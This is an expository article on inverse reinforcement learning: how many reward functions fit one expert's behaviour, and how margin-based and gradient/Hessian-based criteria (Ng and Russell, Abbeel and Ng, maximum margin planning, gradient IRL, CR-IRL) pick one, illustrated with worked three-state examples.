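# Choosing one reward function from the many that fit an expert's behaviour: margin and second-order criteria in inverse reinforcement learning

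## Why an expert's behaviour does not determine a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from demonstrations by an expert, such as a skilled driver, and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is a good choice. This is useful because a designer may have only a very rough idea of the quantity an agent should maximise, as Metelli (2017) notes in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) also observe, in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that people are more comfortable demonstrating the right behaviour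 than describing the intent behind it.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the point back to Russell in 1998 and stress that it holds even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data does not help. An IRL method therefore needs a selection criterion to arrive at one reward. One family of criteria picks the reward under which departing from the expert's policy reduces expected return the most. Margin criteria measure that reduction as a gap between the expert's actions or policy and the alternatives, and second-order criteria measure it by how sharply the expected return curves downwards around the expert's policy. Both kinds choose from the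 same set of candidate rewards, so it is useful to know exactly what that set contains.

### Markov decision processes and value functions

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a starting state, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. In an IRL problem, the observer has the expert's policy, or a sample of trajectories from it, in place of the reward function.

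A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Its expected return J is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

J = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Three further functions break the return down by state and action. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, so that

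Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

with the expectation running over the next state s′. The advantage function is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It gives how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average value in that state. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when none of its advantages is positive anywhere, since a positive advantage would mark a single change of action that raises the return.

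Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires an assumption about how the two relate. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes the three common ones. An optimal expert follows a policy with the highest possible expected return. A soft-optimal expert maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness in its choice of actions. A Boltzmann expert takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its optimal Q-value divided by a temperature, so mistakes that lose more return are rarer. The rest of this section assumes an optimal expert, which is the oldest of the three assumptions.

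### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every reward function consistent with the expert's policy under the chosen assumption. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, describe it as the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimising. For an optimal expert whose action is known in every state, it contains every reward function under which no action has a positive advantage relative to the expert's policy.

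That definition is implicit: it provides a test for a proposed reward but no way of writing the rewards down. An explicit form takes two lines of algebra. Suppose the expert's policy is optimal under some reward r, and let V and A be its value and advantage functions. Substituting Q = V + A into the equation for Q above and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] + A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is at most 0 everywhere and equals 0 at the expert's action.

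The formula is useful because its converse also holds. Any function V of the state, combined with any A that is at most 0 and equals 0 at the expert's action, gives a reward r under which the expert is optimal. Along the expert's path A is 0, so the reward at each step is V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]. When these rewards are discounted and summed, the −γV(s₁) from one step cancels the +γV(s₁) from the next, and so on, until only V at the starting state remains. V is therefore the expert's value function under r, and A is the advantage of each action. Since A is never positive, no action improves on the expert's. Lazzati and Metelli take this discounted version from a 2021 paper by Metelli, Ramponi, Concetti and Restelli. Lindner and colleagues proved the counterpart for problems of fixed length in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

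An expert who sometimes mixes several actions fits the same formula, with A equal to 0 at each of them. Metelli and colleagues point out that it then matters whether the expert ever takes an action, but not how often, because an optimal expert mixes only between equally good actions.

With S states and N actions, a reward function has S·N entries. If the expert takes one action per state, the explicit form has S free values of V and S·(N − 1) free values of A, for a total of S·N. Optimality therefore imposes inequalities on the rewards without reducing the number of dimensions in which they can vary. Under the soft-optimal and Boltzmann assumptions, the expert's action probabilities fix the A term completely, and only the S values of V remain free.

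Several consequences follow at once.

The zero reward, obtained by setting V and A to 0, fits any expert's behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Constant rewards fit for the same reason, and Metelli's thesis lists them among the trivial solutions.

Multiplying V and A by a positive number preserves every sign condition, so any positive multiple of a feasible reward is also feasible and the set is unbounded. The sum of two feasible rewards is feasible too, so the set is a convex cone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) derives the same cone from the occupancy measure of a policy, which is the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. The expected return is proportional to the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares, so each alternative policy adds one linear inequality, which requires the expert's weighted sum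 to be at least as large as the alternative's. The paper then requires the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one, which reduces the cone to a bounded polytope. Some such normalisation matters for every criterion that maximises the return lost by deviating from the expert, because doubling a reward doubles that loss without changing which policy is best.

The remaining freedom is V, and it corresponds to potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state, the potential, and add a discounted difference of potentials to the reward:

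r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give a short proof that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The new optimal Q-function is the old one minus Φ(s), and subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state cannot change which action is best. In the explicit form, shaping replaces V with V − Φ and leaves A unchanged. Since V can be any function of the state, shaping a feasible reward always gives another feasible reward. Two feasible rewards with the same expert advantages always differ by a shaping term, so demonstrations in one environment can never distinguish them.

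### Three states in a line

For example, suppose three states in a row are numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. The agent can move left or right, and moving outward from either end leaves it in place. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward depends only on the agent's current state, with values R1, R2 and R3. The expert always goes right.

When rewards sit on states, the comparison between actions simplifies. The immediate reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the better action is the one that leads to the higher expected next-state value, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture on Ng and Russell's paper, sets out. The expert's values are

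- V(3) = R3 + 0.9·R3 + 0.81·R3 + … = 10·R3,
- V(2) = R2 + 0.9·V(3) = R2 + 9·R3,
- V(1) = R1 + 0.9·V(2) = R1 + 0.9·R2 + 8.1·R3.

In state 3, going right means staying and going left leads to state 2, so the expert's choice requires V(3) ≥ V(2), which reduces to R3 ≥ R2. In state 1, going right leads to state 2 and going left means staying. This requires V(2) ≥ V(1), or R1 ≤ 0.1·R2 + 0.9·R3. State 2 requires V(3) ≥ V(1), which already follows from the other two. The feasible set is therefore

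R3 ≥ R2 and R1 ≤ 0.1·R2 + 0.9·R3.

The second inequality can be rewritten as R1 − R2 ≤ 0.9·(R3 − R2). The expert will therefore leave state 1 even if its reward is higher than state 2's, as long as the difference is at most nine tenths of the difference between the rewards of states 3 and 2. Only differences between the rewards appear, so adding the same constant to all three changes nothing. Potential-based shaping can do no more than add such a constant here. For the shaping term to depend only on the state, the potential must be the same after a left move as after a right move, which forces it to be equal in all three states.

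Putting rewards on states reduces the free numbers from six to three, but the feasible set is still large. If R1, R2 and R3 must be non-negative and sum to one, the candidates form a triangle. The feasible part is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0, 1), (9/19, 0, 10/19), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), which covers about 32% of the triangle's area. Even an observer who knows the expert's choice in every state without error can therefore rule out only about two thirds of the candidates.

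Here are three rewards from the set. Each has a gap of 1 between its highest and lowest values, which keeps their scales roughly comparable.

| Reward (R1, R2, R3) | Expert's values V(1), V(2), V(3) | Advantage of going left in states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 8.1, 9, 10 | −0.81, −1.71, −0.90 |
| (0.8, 0, 1) | 8.9, 9, 10 | −0.09, −0.99, −0.90 |
| (−1, −0.5, 0) | −1.45, −0.5, 0 | −0.855, −1.305, −0.45 |

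The reward (0, 0, 1) describes an agent with a single goal at the right-hand end. Under (0.8, 0, 1), state 1 gives nearly as much reward as state 3, and the expert crosses a middle state with no reward to gain the small difference. The reward (−1, −0.5, 0) describes an agent that is penalised until it reaches state 3, with a smaller penalty in state 2 than in state 1. Going right everywhere is the only optimal policy under all three rewards, because every advantage in the last column is strictly negative. On the boundary of the set, it is no longer the only optimal policy. For example, the reward (0, 1, 1) also fits the expert, but an agent in state 3 loses nothing by stepping back to state 2.

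Knowing the discount factor helped here, but an observer may not know it. For a general γ the second inequality becomes R1 ≤ (1 − γ)·R2 + γ·R3, so at γ = 0.5 the reward (0.8, 0, 1) is no longer in the feasible set, because a more impatient agent would stay in state 1. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore extends the feasible set to pairs of a reward and a discount factor.

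The derivation also relied on the expert's choice in all three states. An expert who starts in state 1 passes through all of them, but one who starts in state 3 stays there, so the demonstrations don't show what they would do in states 1 and 2. Lazzati and colleagues define the feasible set to cover this case, requiring only that the expert's return from the starting state be the highest possible. The larger set includes (1.1, 0, 1), which gives state 1 the highest reward. Staying in state 3 is still optimal because it is worth 10, whereas leaving for state 1 means passing through state 2, where the reward is 0, and is worth 1 + 0.81·11 = 9.91.

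A modeller who assumes a simple form for the reward to remove the ambiguity may also rule out every informative candidate. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies rewards that are linear combinations of given features, and shows that with an unlucky choice of features the feasible set contains only the zero reward.

### Why the choice matters

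The ambiguity matters because people recover rewards to understand the expert's motives or, more often, to train an agent, possibly under conditions the expert never faced, and feasible rewards are not interchangeable for these purposes. It would do little harm if the only aim were to repeat the expert's actions in the same environment, because behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's policy by supervised learning, can do that without a reward.

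Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can differ in how quickly an agent learns from them. An agent that starts in state 1 with the reward (0, 0, 1) receives only zeros until it reaches state 3, and only then can it begin to learn which earlier moves helped. Shaping that reward with the expert's value function as the potential turns it into the advantage function, which is 0 for every move to the right and −0.81, −1.71 or −0.90 for a move to the left from state 1, 2 or 3. The optimal policy is the same, but each mistake is now penalised immediately by the full long-run return it loses, so an agent that considered only its next reward would act correctly.

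Feasible rewards also differ in what they imply about policies other than the expert's, as Lazzati and colleagues emphasise. Suppose an agent starts in state 1 and does the opposite of the expert, always going left. Its return is 8.1 below the expert's under (0, 0, 1) and 8.55 below under (−1, −0.5, 0), but only 0.9 below under (0.8, 0, 1). Demonstrations of the expert's policy on this line are not enough to determine which reward is right.

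Such differences lead to different behaviour once the environment changes. For example, if a wall is added between states 2 and 3, a move right from state 2 leaves the agent where it is. Starting in state 2, an agent with reward (0.8, 0, 1) should go to state 1 and stay there. Under (−1, −0.5, 0), it should keep trying to move right, since state 2 has the higher reward of the two states it can reach. Under (0, 0, 1), it has no reason to prefer any action. Shaping also stops being harmless if the shaped reward was computed from the old transitions. The advantage function of (0.8, 0, 1) still gives −0.99 for a step left from state 2 and 0 for a step right, so an agent trained on it stays in state 2, while one trained on the unshaped reward goes to state 1.

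An IRL method that returns a single reward selects it from several that explain the demonstrations equally well, whether or not its designers intended it to. Metelli and colleagues list maximum margin, maximum entropy and the minimum eigenvalue of a Hessian matrix among the explicit rules used to make this choice. Other methods have no explicit rule and return whichever of these rewards their optimisation routine happens to reach.

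## Choosing the reward that puts the expert furthest ahead of the alternatives

A feasible set that contains the zero reward is of little use, so Ng and Russell chose, among the rewards that make the expert optimal, the one under which the expert's behaviour beats its alternatives by the widest margin. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* offers this as a heuristic for removing degeneracy. It avoids the trivial cases because no policy beats any other under a zero or constant reward. Ng and Russell measured the margin one action at a time. Later methods measured it between whole policies, which changed both the reward they returned and what they could guarantee.

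### Ng and Russell's linear program

The program assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate it for rewards that depend only on the state. For each state s, let the gap g(s) be the expected next-state value after the expert's action, minus the same quantity after the best of the other actions:

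g(s) = E[V(s′) | expert's action] − max over other actions a of E[V(s′) | a],

where V is the expert's value function. The program looks for the rewards R(s) that

maximise Σ g(s) − λ·Σ |R(s)|, subject to g(s) ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax in every state.

The optimality constraint g(s) ≥ 0 keeps the solution inside the feasible set. The first sum increases with the expert's lead over the next-best action and doesn't depend on how bad the remaining actions are. When the reward depends only on the state, the next-best action has an advantage of −γ·g(s), so taking it loses more expected return when g(s) is larger.

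The bound Rmax is the normalisation that stops the objective from growing without limit. Zhu and colleagues note that its exact value does not affect which states receive a non-zero reward.

The remaining term is an L1 penalty, equal to λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. It reflects a second idea of Ng and Russell's about what makes a reward meaningful, which is that it should be simple. Zhu and colleagues describe this as sparsity, meaning that the reward is zero in most states. A larger λ therefore favours simpler rewards, even if their margin is smaller.

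V is a linear function of the rewards once the expert's policy and the transitions are fixed. Each gap is then the smallest of several linear functions. Adding one auxiliary variable per state lets a standard solver maximise the sum of the gaps.

### The program on the three-state line

On the line from the previous section, where the expert always goes right and γ is 0.9, the gaps are

- state 1: V(2) − V(1) = 0.1·R2 + 0.9·R3 − R1,
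- state 2: V(3) − V(1) = 1.9·R3 − 0.9·R2 − R1,
- state 3: V(3) − V(2) = R3 − R2.

They add up to 3.8·R3 − 2·R1 − 1.8·R2. With Rmax = 1, the problem separates into three, one for each reward value. Raising R3 from 0 to 1 adds 3.8 to the objective and subtracts λ, so it increases the objective as long as λ is below 3.8. Lowering R1 to −1 increases it when λ is below 2, and lowering R2 to −1 increases it when λ is below 1.8. All the resulting reward functions satisfy the optimality constraints.

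| Penalty λ | Solution (R1, R2, R3) | Sum of gaps | Shifted and scaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) | 7.6 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1.8 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 5.8 | (0, 0.5, 1) |
| 2 to 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | none |

The expert's behaviour is the same in every row, so the rewards differ only because λ does. The last column helps show how much the choice matters. Shifting or rescaling the rewards doesn't change how they rank policies on this line, so the first and third solutions describe the same agent, one that cares only about state 3. The second describes an agent that also prefers the middle state to the left-hand one.

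That difference affects behaviour once a wall separates states 2 and 3. With λ at 1.9, an agent that starts in state 2 learns to stay there. With λ at 1.7 or 2.1, it is indifferent between staying and walking back to state 1. Even the first and third solutions lead to different behaviour in a longer corridor if the added states have a reward of 0, because 0 is better than −1.

Zhu and colleagues propose setting λ automatically. They derive the critical value above which the zero reward is optimal (3.8 here) and search for a λ just below it. On the line this gives (0, 0, 1), the simplest reward that still explains anything. The range allowed for the rewards also matters. Zhu and colleagues let users who know the reward is non-negative restrict it to between 0 and 1, and the answer is then (0, 0, 1) for every λ below 3.8. Both conventions are sensible, but they reflect a preference for simple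 rewards and add no evidence about the expert.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the program on a 16-by-16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. Given the complete optimal policy, a solver recovered a reward in 1.65 seconds. Its cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.85, where 1 would mean the two were the same up to scale. The optimal policy under the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. The constraints make the expert's policy optimal under any reward the program returns, so the disagreements in the other 6% probably come from ties between actions or rounding in the solver.

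Ties are possible because the objective adds up the gaps. A large gap in one state can make up for a gap of zero in another, and where the gap is zero the expert's action is only one of several optimal ones. An observer often has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, and if actions tie under those estimates, a small error can mean that the expert's action is worse than another under the true probabilities. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that earlier methods did not guarantee that a reward computed from such estimates would keep the expert optimal under the true transitions. It replaces the linear program with a version of the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. The paper analyses how many samples this formulation needs, and in its experiments the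 formulation did better than the linear program at keeping the expert optimal.

The constraints also require the expert to behave consistently. An expert who pursues several goals in turn may go left in a state at one time and right in the same state at another, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the program is then likely to return only the zero reward. They therefore divide the recording into segments and infer one reward per subgoal.

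### A margin between whole policies

A few recorded trajectories often leave the expert's action unknown in most states. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by comparing the returns of whole policies. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s). In a driving task, the features might be which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car.

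The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ].

The expected return is then J = w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights are. An observer can estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over recorded trajectories.

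The max-margin method builds up a list of rival policies:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that maximise t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) + t for every policy π on the list.
3. Stop if t is at most a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s), add it to the list and return to step 2.

The margin, t, is the amount by which the expert's return exceeds that of the best rival found so far. Because the method limits the Euclidean length of w, step 2 is a quadratic program rather than a linear one. It is the same problem that a support vector machine solves to separate the expert's feature expectations from those of the rivals.

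If each state on the three-state line has its own feature, the weights are R1, R2 and R3. Starting from state 1, the expert has μ_E = (1, 0.9, 8.1). Suppose the method starts with the policy that always goes left, for which μ = (10, 0, 0). The best weights point along μ_E − μ = (−9, 0.9, 8.1), which scales to (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67) at length 1. The optimal policy for this reward goes right everywhere, which matches the expert, so the margin falls to zero and the method stops.

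If the first policy instead alternates between states 1 and 2, the same steps give (−0.43, −0.39, 0.82). These weights make the left-hand and middle states nearly equal, whereas the first set made the middle state far better. The result therefore depends on the arbitrary starting policy, as it depended on λ in the linear program.

Abbeel and Ng say openly that their method may never recover the true reward. Their guarantee concerns the policy, and it follows from a short argument. If the learned policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, then for any weights of length at most 1 the two returns differ by at most ε. That includes the true weights, which nobody needs to know. With k features, the method stops after a number of rounds of order

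k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

They also bound the number of expert trajectories that suffices for a confidence of 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

For three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 2,900 trajectories. This is a worst-case figure; on the deterministic line, one trajectory determines μ_E.

The guarantee does not ensure that any single policy on the list matches the expert, so the method may return a mixture that picks one of the policies at random at the start of each run. Alternatively, a person can inspect the policies and choose one. The expert does not need to be optimal, because the guarantee is only about matching the expert's return. If the features cannot exactly express the true reward, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to the size of the misfit.

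In practice, the method needed much less data than the bound suggests. Abbeel and Ng tried it on 128-by-128 grids divided into 64 blocks, with a reward that was constant within each block and zero in most of them. The agent came close to the expert's return with only a few expert trajectories, while methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed far more. In a second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many cars as possible. The method reproduced each style, at least qualitatively.

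The recovered driving weights mostly made sense. For the driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored other traffic, the weight on that lane was 0.81, while the weight on collisions was only 0.01. But Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far. That interpretation fits, because the weights depend on which policies have been found, and once one of them matches the expert there is no difference left to detect.

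### A margin that grows with the size of the mistake

Abbeel and Ng's method asks for the same lead over every rival, whether the rival makes one small detour or does everything wrong. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, made the required lead depend on how different the rival's behaviour is. They measured the difference with a loss L(π), for example the number of states a planned path visits that the teacher's path did not. For a single demonstration, their method is to

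minimise ½‖w‖² + C·ζ, subject to w·μ_E + ζ ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π.

Here the required lead is fixed and the method finds the smallest weights that achieve it, which is equivalent to maximizing the margin per unit of weight. The slack ζ allows the expert to fall short of the required lead, with a penalty set by C. An imperfect demonstration therefore only increases the objective, whereas under the strict constraints of Ng and Russell's program it may leave only trivial rewards such as zero.

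On the line, let the loss be the discounted number of left moves and allow no slack. Going left must then have an advantage of at most −1 in every state. The smallest rewards that satisfy this are (−0.44, −0.33, 0.78). A heavier loss for going left in state 1 would push R1 lower relative to R2. The designer can therefore use the loss to express which mistakes are worse, which Ratliff and colleagues recommend as a way of adding prior knowledge.

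The formula has one constraint per policy, which is too many to list. Ratliff and colleagues replaced these constraints with a single planning problem. In each round, a planner finds the best policy for the current reward plus the loss. This policy is the rival that violates its constraint most or, if no constraint is violated, comes closest to violating it. The method then moves the weights towards the expert's features and away from the rival's. The weights converge to the minimum if the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

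The training data can come from many maps, each with its own start and goal, because the learner must plan on maps the teacher never saw. Ratliff and colleagues bound the total loss of a learner that attempts n such problems in sequence and sees the correct answer after each attempt. If the features are bounded and some weights w* achieve the full margin on every problem, the total loss is at most ‖w*‖·√(n(1 + ln n)), so the average loss per problem shrinks towards zero as n grows. The size of the map does not appear in the bound. They note that this depends on the loss-scaled margin, and that a loss that counted every wrong path as equally wrong would give a much weaker bound that grew with the map.

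This guarantee concerns how closely the learner resembles the teacher, as measured by the loss, whereas Abbeel and Ng's concerns the learner's return under the true reward. Ratliff and colleagues regard matching feature expectations as a strong requirement, because it makes the learner nearly as good as the expert under every reward that is linear in the features. For their own method, they do not claim that a true reward exists.

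The method was tested on route planning for outdoor robots. A single example path on a satellite image was enough to train a planner that followed roads in a different region, and an example that kept to the trees produced a planner that did the same. On a second map, built from helicopter laser scans, the method outperformed a classifier that predicted the teacher's next step. The classifier was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths were poor, probably because its errors accumulate over a long route. The method also clearly outperformed planning with costs assigned to regions by hand. These results suggest that a margin-based reward can carry over to new terrain when the features describe the terrain well and the new problems resemble the old ones.

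Both policy-level methods must solve a planning problem in every round. The curvature criterion in Metelli's thesis is a local counterpart of the margin. It measures the loss from small changes to the expert's policy and does not require a list of alternative policies.

### Actions the expert never takes

A small example shows how a margin can affect the part of the reward that the demonstrations don't determine. Suppose a single state has three actions, each leading back to it. Their true rewards are 1, 0.9 and −1, and the expert always takes the first.

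With rewards on actions, Ng and Russell's objective becomes r1 − max(r2, r3). If each reward lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is 2, and only (1, −1, −1) achieves it. The true gap is only 0.1, so this solution makes the expert's choice look far more important than it was. It also gives a nearly perfect action the same reward as a terrible one. The two actions still get equal rewards under the L1 penalty, where the solution is (1, 0, 0) for λ between 0.5 and 1, and all zeros above that.

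This matters only if the first action becomes unavailable. The agent then has no reason to prefer the second action to the third. If it chooses between them at random, it earns −0.05 per step on average, when it could have earned 0.9 by always taking the better one.

Abbeel and Ng's method can reverse the order of the second and third actions, which is worse than a tie. If its arbitrary first policy always takes the second action, the weights are (0.71, −0.71, 0), and the next policy matches the expert, so the method stops. This reward ranks the third action above the second, so an agent that can no longer take the first action will choose the third, the worst available. If the first policy had always taken the third action, the order would have been correct. Maximum margin planning gives a tie when both deviations have a loss of 1. When the loss is 2 for the third action and 1 for the second,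 it gives (1, 0, −1), which has the correct order, but the designer had to know that order to set the losses.

Ng and Russell proposed the margin to exclude degenerate rewards, by picking one that "maximally differentiates the observed policy" from others, and it still does so in this example for any λ below 1. Abbeel and Ng promised a policy as good as the expert's in the expert's own environment, and their method finds one here whichever policy it starts from.

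The defence is weaker for anyone who plans to reuse the reward. Abbeel and Ng justify learning a reward by citing the field's presumption that it is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task, but (1, −1, −1) transfers badly. The demonstrations can't correct it, because an optimal expert who always has the first action available gives no evidence about how the other two rank. Any method that returns a single reward has to get that ranking from somewhere else.

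## Rewards for which the expert has no small change worth making

Abbeel and Ng's margin method compares the expert's policy with other policies, each of which a planner has to compute. A test that takes less computation and needs no planner compares the expert's policy only with slight variations of it. If the expert is doing as well as possible, no small change to the policy should raise the expected return, so the slope of the return at that policy should be zero. This first-order condition rules out every reward that gives a non-zero slope there. However, it assumes that the observed policy, including any mistakes, is exactly what the expert wanted.

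### The policy gradient theorem

To have a slope, a policy needs numbers that can vary smoothly. Suppose that π depends on k parameters, collected in a vector θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The policy gradient ∇J is the vector of the k derivatives of expected return with respect to these parameters. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that

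∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a),

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under π.

The proof applies the product rule to V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a). Changing θ changes the action probabilities in s, which gives the term ∇π·Q. It also changes the value of the next state, which gives γE[∇V(s′)]. Repeating the step for s′ and every later state produces one ∇π·Q term per future visit, discounted by how far ahead it is. Grouping these terms by state gives the weights d(s). The formula contains no derivative of d(s), even though a new policy leads the agent to different states, so an observer can estimate the gradient from trajectories of the current policy alone.

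Since ∇π equals π·∇log π, the gradient is also the sum of ∇log π(a|s)·Q(s, a) over all state-action pairs, weighted by how often the expert visits each one. It is zero when Q is orthogonal, under that weighting, to each of the k derivatives of log π. For a fixed policy, every Q-value is a weighted sum of rewards, so setting the gradient to zero gives k linear equations in the reward. Each independent equation lowers the dimension of the space of rewards by one, unlike the inequalities that define the feasible set.

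Sutton and colleagues note that adding any function of the state to Q leaves the gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero. Potential-based shaping adds such a function to Q, so a shaped reward satisfies the first-order condition exactly when the original does.

The three-state line shows the condition at work. Suppose the expert now goes right only nine times out of ten, and the observer describes the policy with a single parameter p, the probability of going right in any state. Starting from state 1 with γ = 0.9, the derivative at p = 0.9 is approximately

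dJ/dp = 10.8·R3 − 7.2·R2 − 3.6·R1,

which is zero when R3 is about 0.67·R2 + 0.33·R1. The reward (0, 0, 1) fails this test, because under it the expert would gain by going right even more often. In fact, every reward that makes "always go right" optimal fails, apart from the constant ones, since each of them values state 3 at least as highly as the other two states. The reward (0, 1, 0.67) passes. It describes an agent that likes the middle state best and so has a reason to step back now and then.

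### Gradient inverse reinforcement learning

Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, turned the condition into a method called gradient IRL. The designer supplies a family of rewards with adjustable weights ω, and the method picks the weights that minimize the length of the policy gradient at the expert's policy. If the expert is optimal for some reward in the family, the minimum is zero. Otherwise, the method returns the reward that gives the expert the least incentive to change. Pirotta and Restelli warn that this answer is reliable only if the remaining gradient is small, and how small it must be depends on the problem.

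The method takes the least computation when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each feature then has its own expected return and policy gradient, and the gradient for the whole reward is the weighted sum of the feature gradients. The observer estimates each feature's gradient once, by multiplying the feature's discounted total in each recorded trajectory by the summed derivatives of log π and averaging the results. Trying another reward only changes the weights on these gradients, so the observer doesn't have to solve a new planning problem. Finding weights that make the weighted sum zero is a standard linear algebra problem.

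All-zero weights would also give a gradient of zero, so Pirotta and Restelli require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. On the line, with one feature per state, the solutions then form a segment from (0.75, 0, 0.25) to (0, 0.60, 0.40). The gradient is zero at every point on this segment, including the uninformative (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the method cannot choose between them. Pirotta and Restelli expect this when there are more reward weights than policy parameters, and suggest adding a rule, such as a preference for rewards that use few features.

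If the solution is unique, they can also bound the effect of estimation error. Let ε be the largest error in any feature's gradient. Let ρ measure how widely the gradients spread out, as the radius of the largest ball (of one dimension fewer than the number of features) that fits inside their convex hull. If ε is smaller than ρ, the distance between the expert's weights and the recovered ones is at most

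√(2·(1 − √(1 − (ε/ρ)²))).

The bound is 0.10 when ε/ρ = 0.1 and 0.52 when ε/ρ = 0.5. When the gradients nearly line up, ρ is small, so the bound is weak even if the estimates are accurate.

The estimate relies on action probabilities that change smoothly with θ, so if the expert is deterministic, the observer must either know the transition probabilities or make the policy random, for example by adding Gaussian noise to its actions. If the policy class fixes the amount of noise, no parameter can remove it, and the reward does not have to explain it to meet the condition. In the line example, however, changing p could have removed the slips, so they counted as intended under the condition.

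A nonzero gradient can also be informative if the agent is still learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that each update in an observed sequence of improving policies follows the gradient, and infers the reward from the direction of the updates.

### Building the rewards from the demonstrations

Gradient IRL can only search the family that the designer supplies. Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning (CR-IRL), the method in Metelli's thesis, constructs the family itself. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2020), in *On the use of the policy gradient and Hessian*, later published a journal version. Its first two phases find rewards that meet the first-order condition, and a third phase uses second derivatives to choose one of them. As Metelli describes them, the first two phases run as follows:

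1. Fit a parametric policy to the demonstrations by behavioural cloning. The fitted θ is the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability.
2. Estimate d(s) by adding γᵗ for each visit to s at time t and averaging over the trajectories. Multiply by π(a|s) to get the weight of each visited state-action pair.
3. Build a matrix with one row per visited pair and one column per policy parameter. Each row contains the derivatives of log π for that pair, multiplied by the pair's weight.
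4. Find every function of the visited pairs that is orthogonal to all the columns. Singular value decomposition does this by splitting the matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The directions with zero strength are the compatible Q-features φ.
5. Turn each Q-feature into a reward feature by subtracting its average under the policy: ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) − Σ_b π(b|s) φ(s, b).
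6. Apply singular value decomposition again, because the subtraction leaves features that are no longer perpendicular to one another.

Any weighted sum of Q-features is also orthogonal to the columns, so it makes the policy gradient zero. Metelli calls the Q-features "compatible" after a term of Sutton and colleagues, whose compatible functions are combinations of the derivatives of log π. Metelli's Q-features are instead orthogonal to all such combinations.

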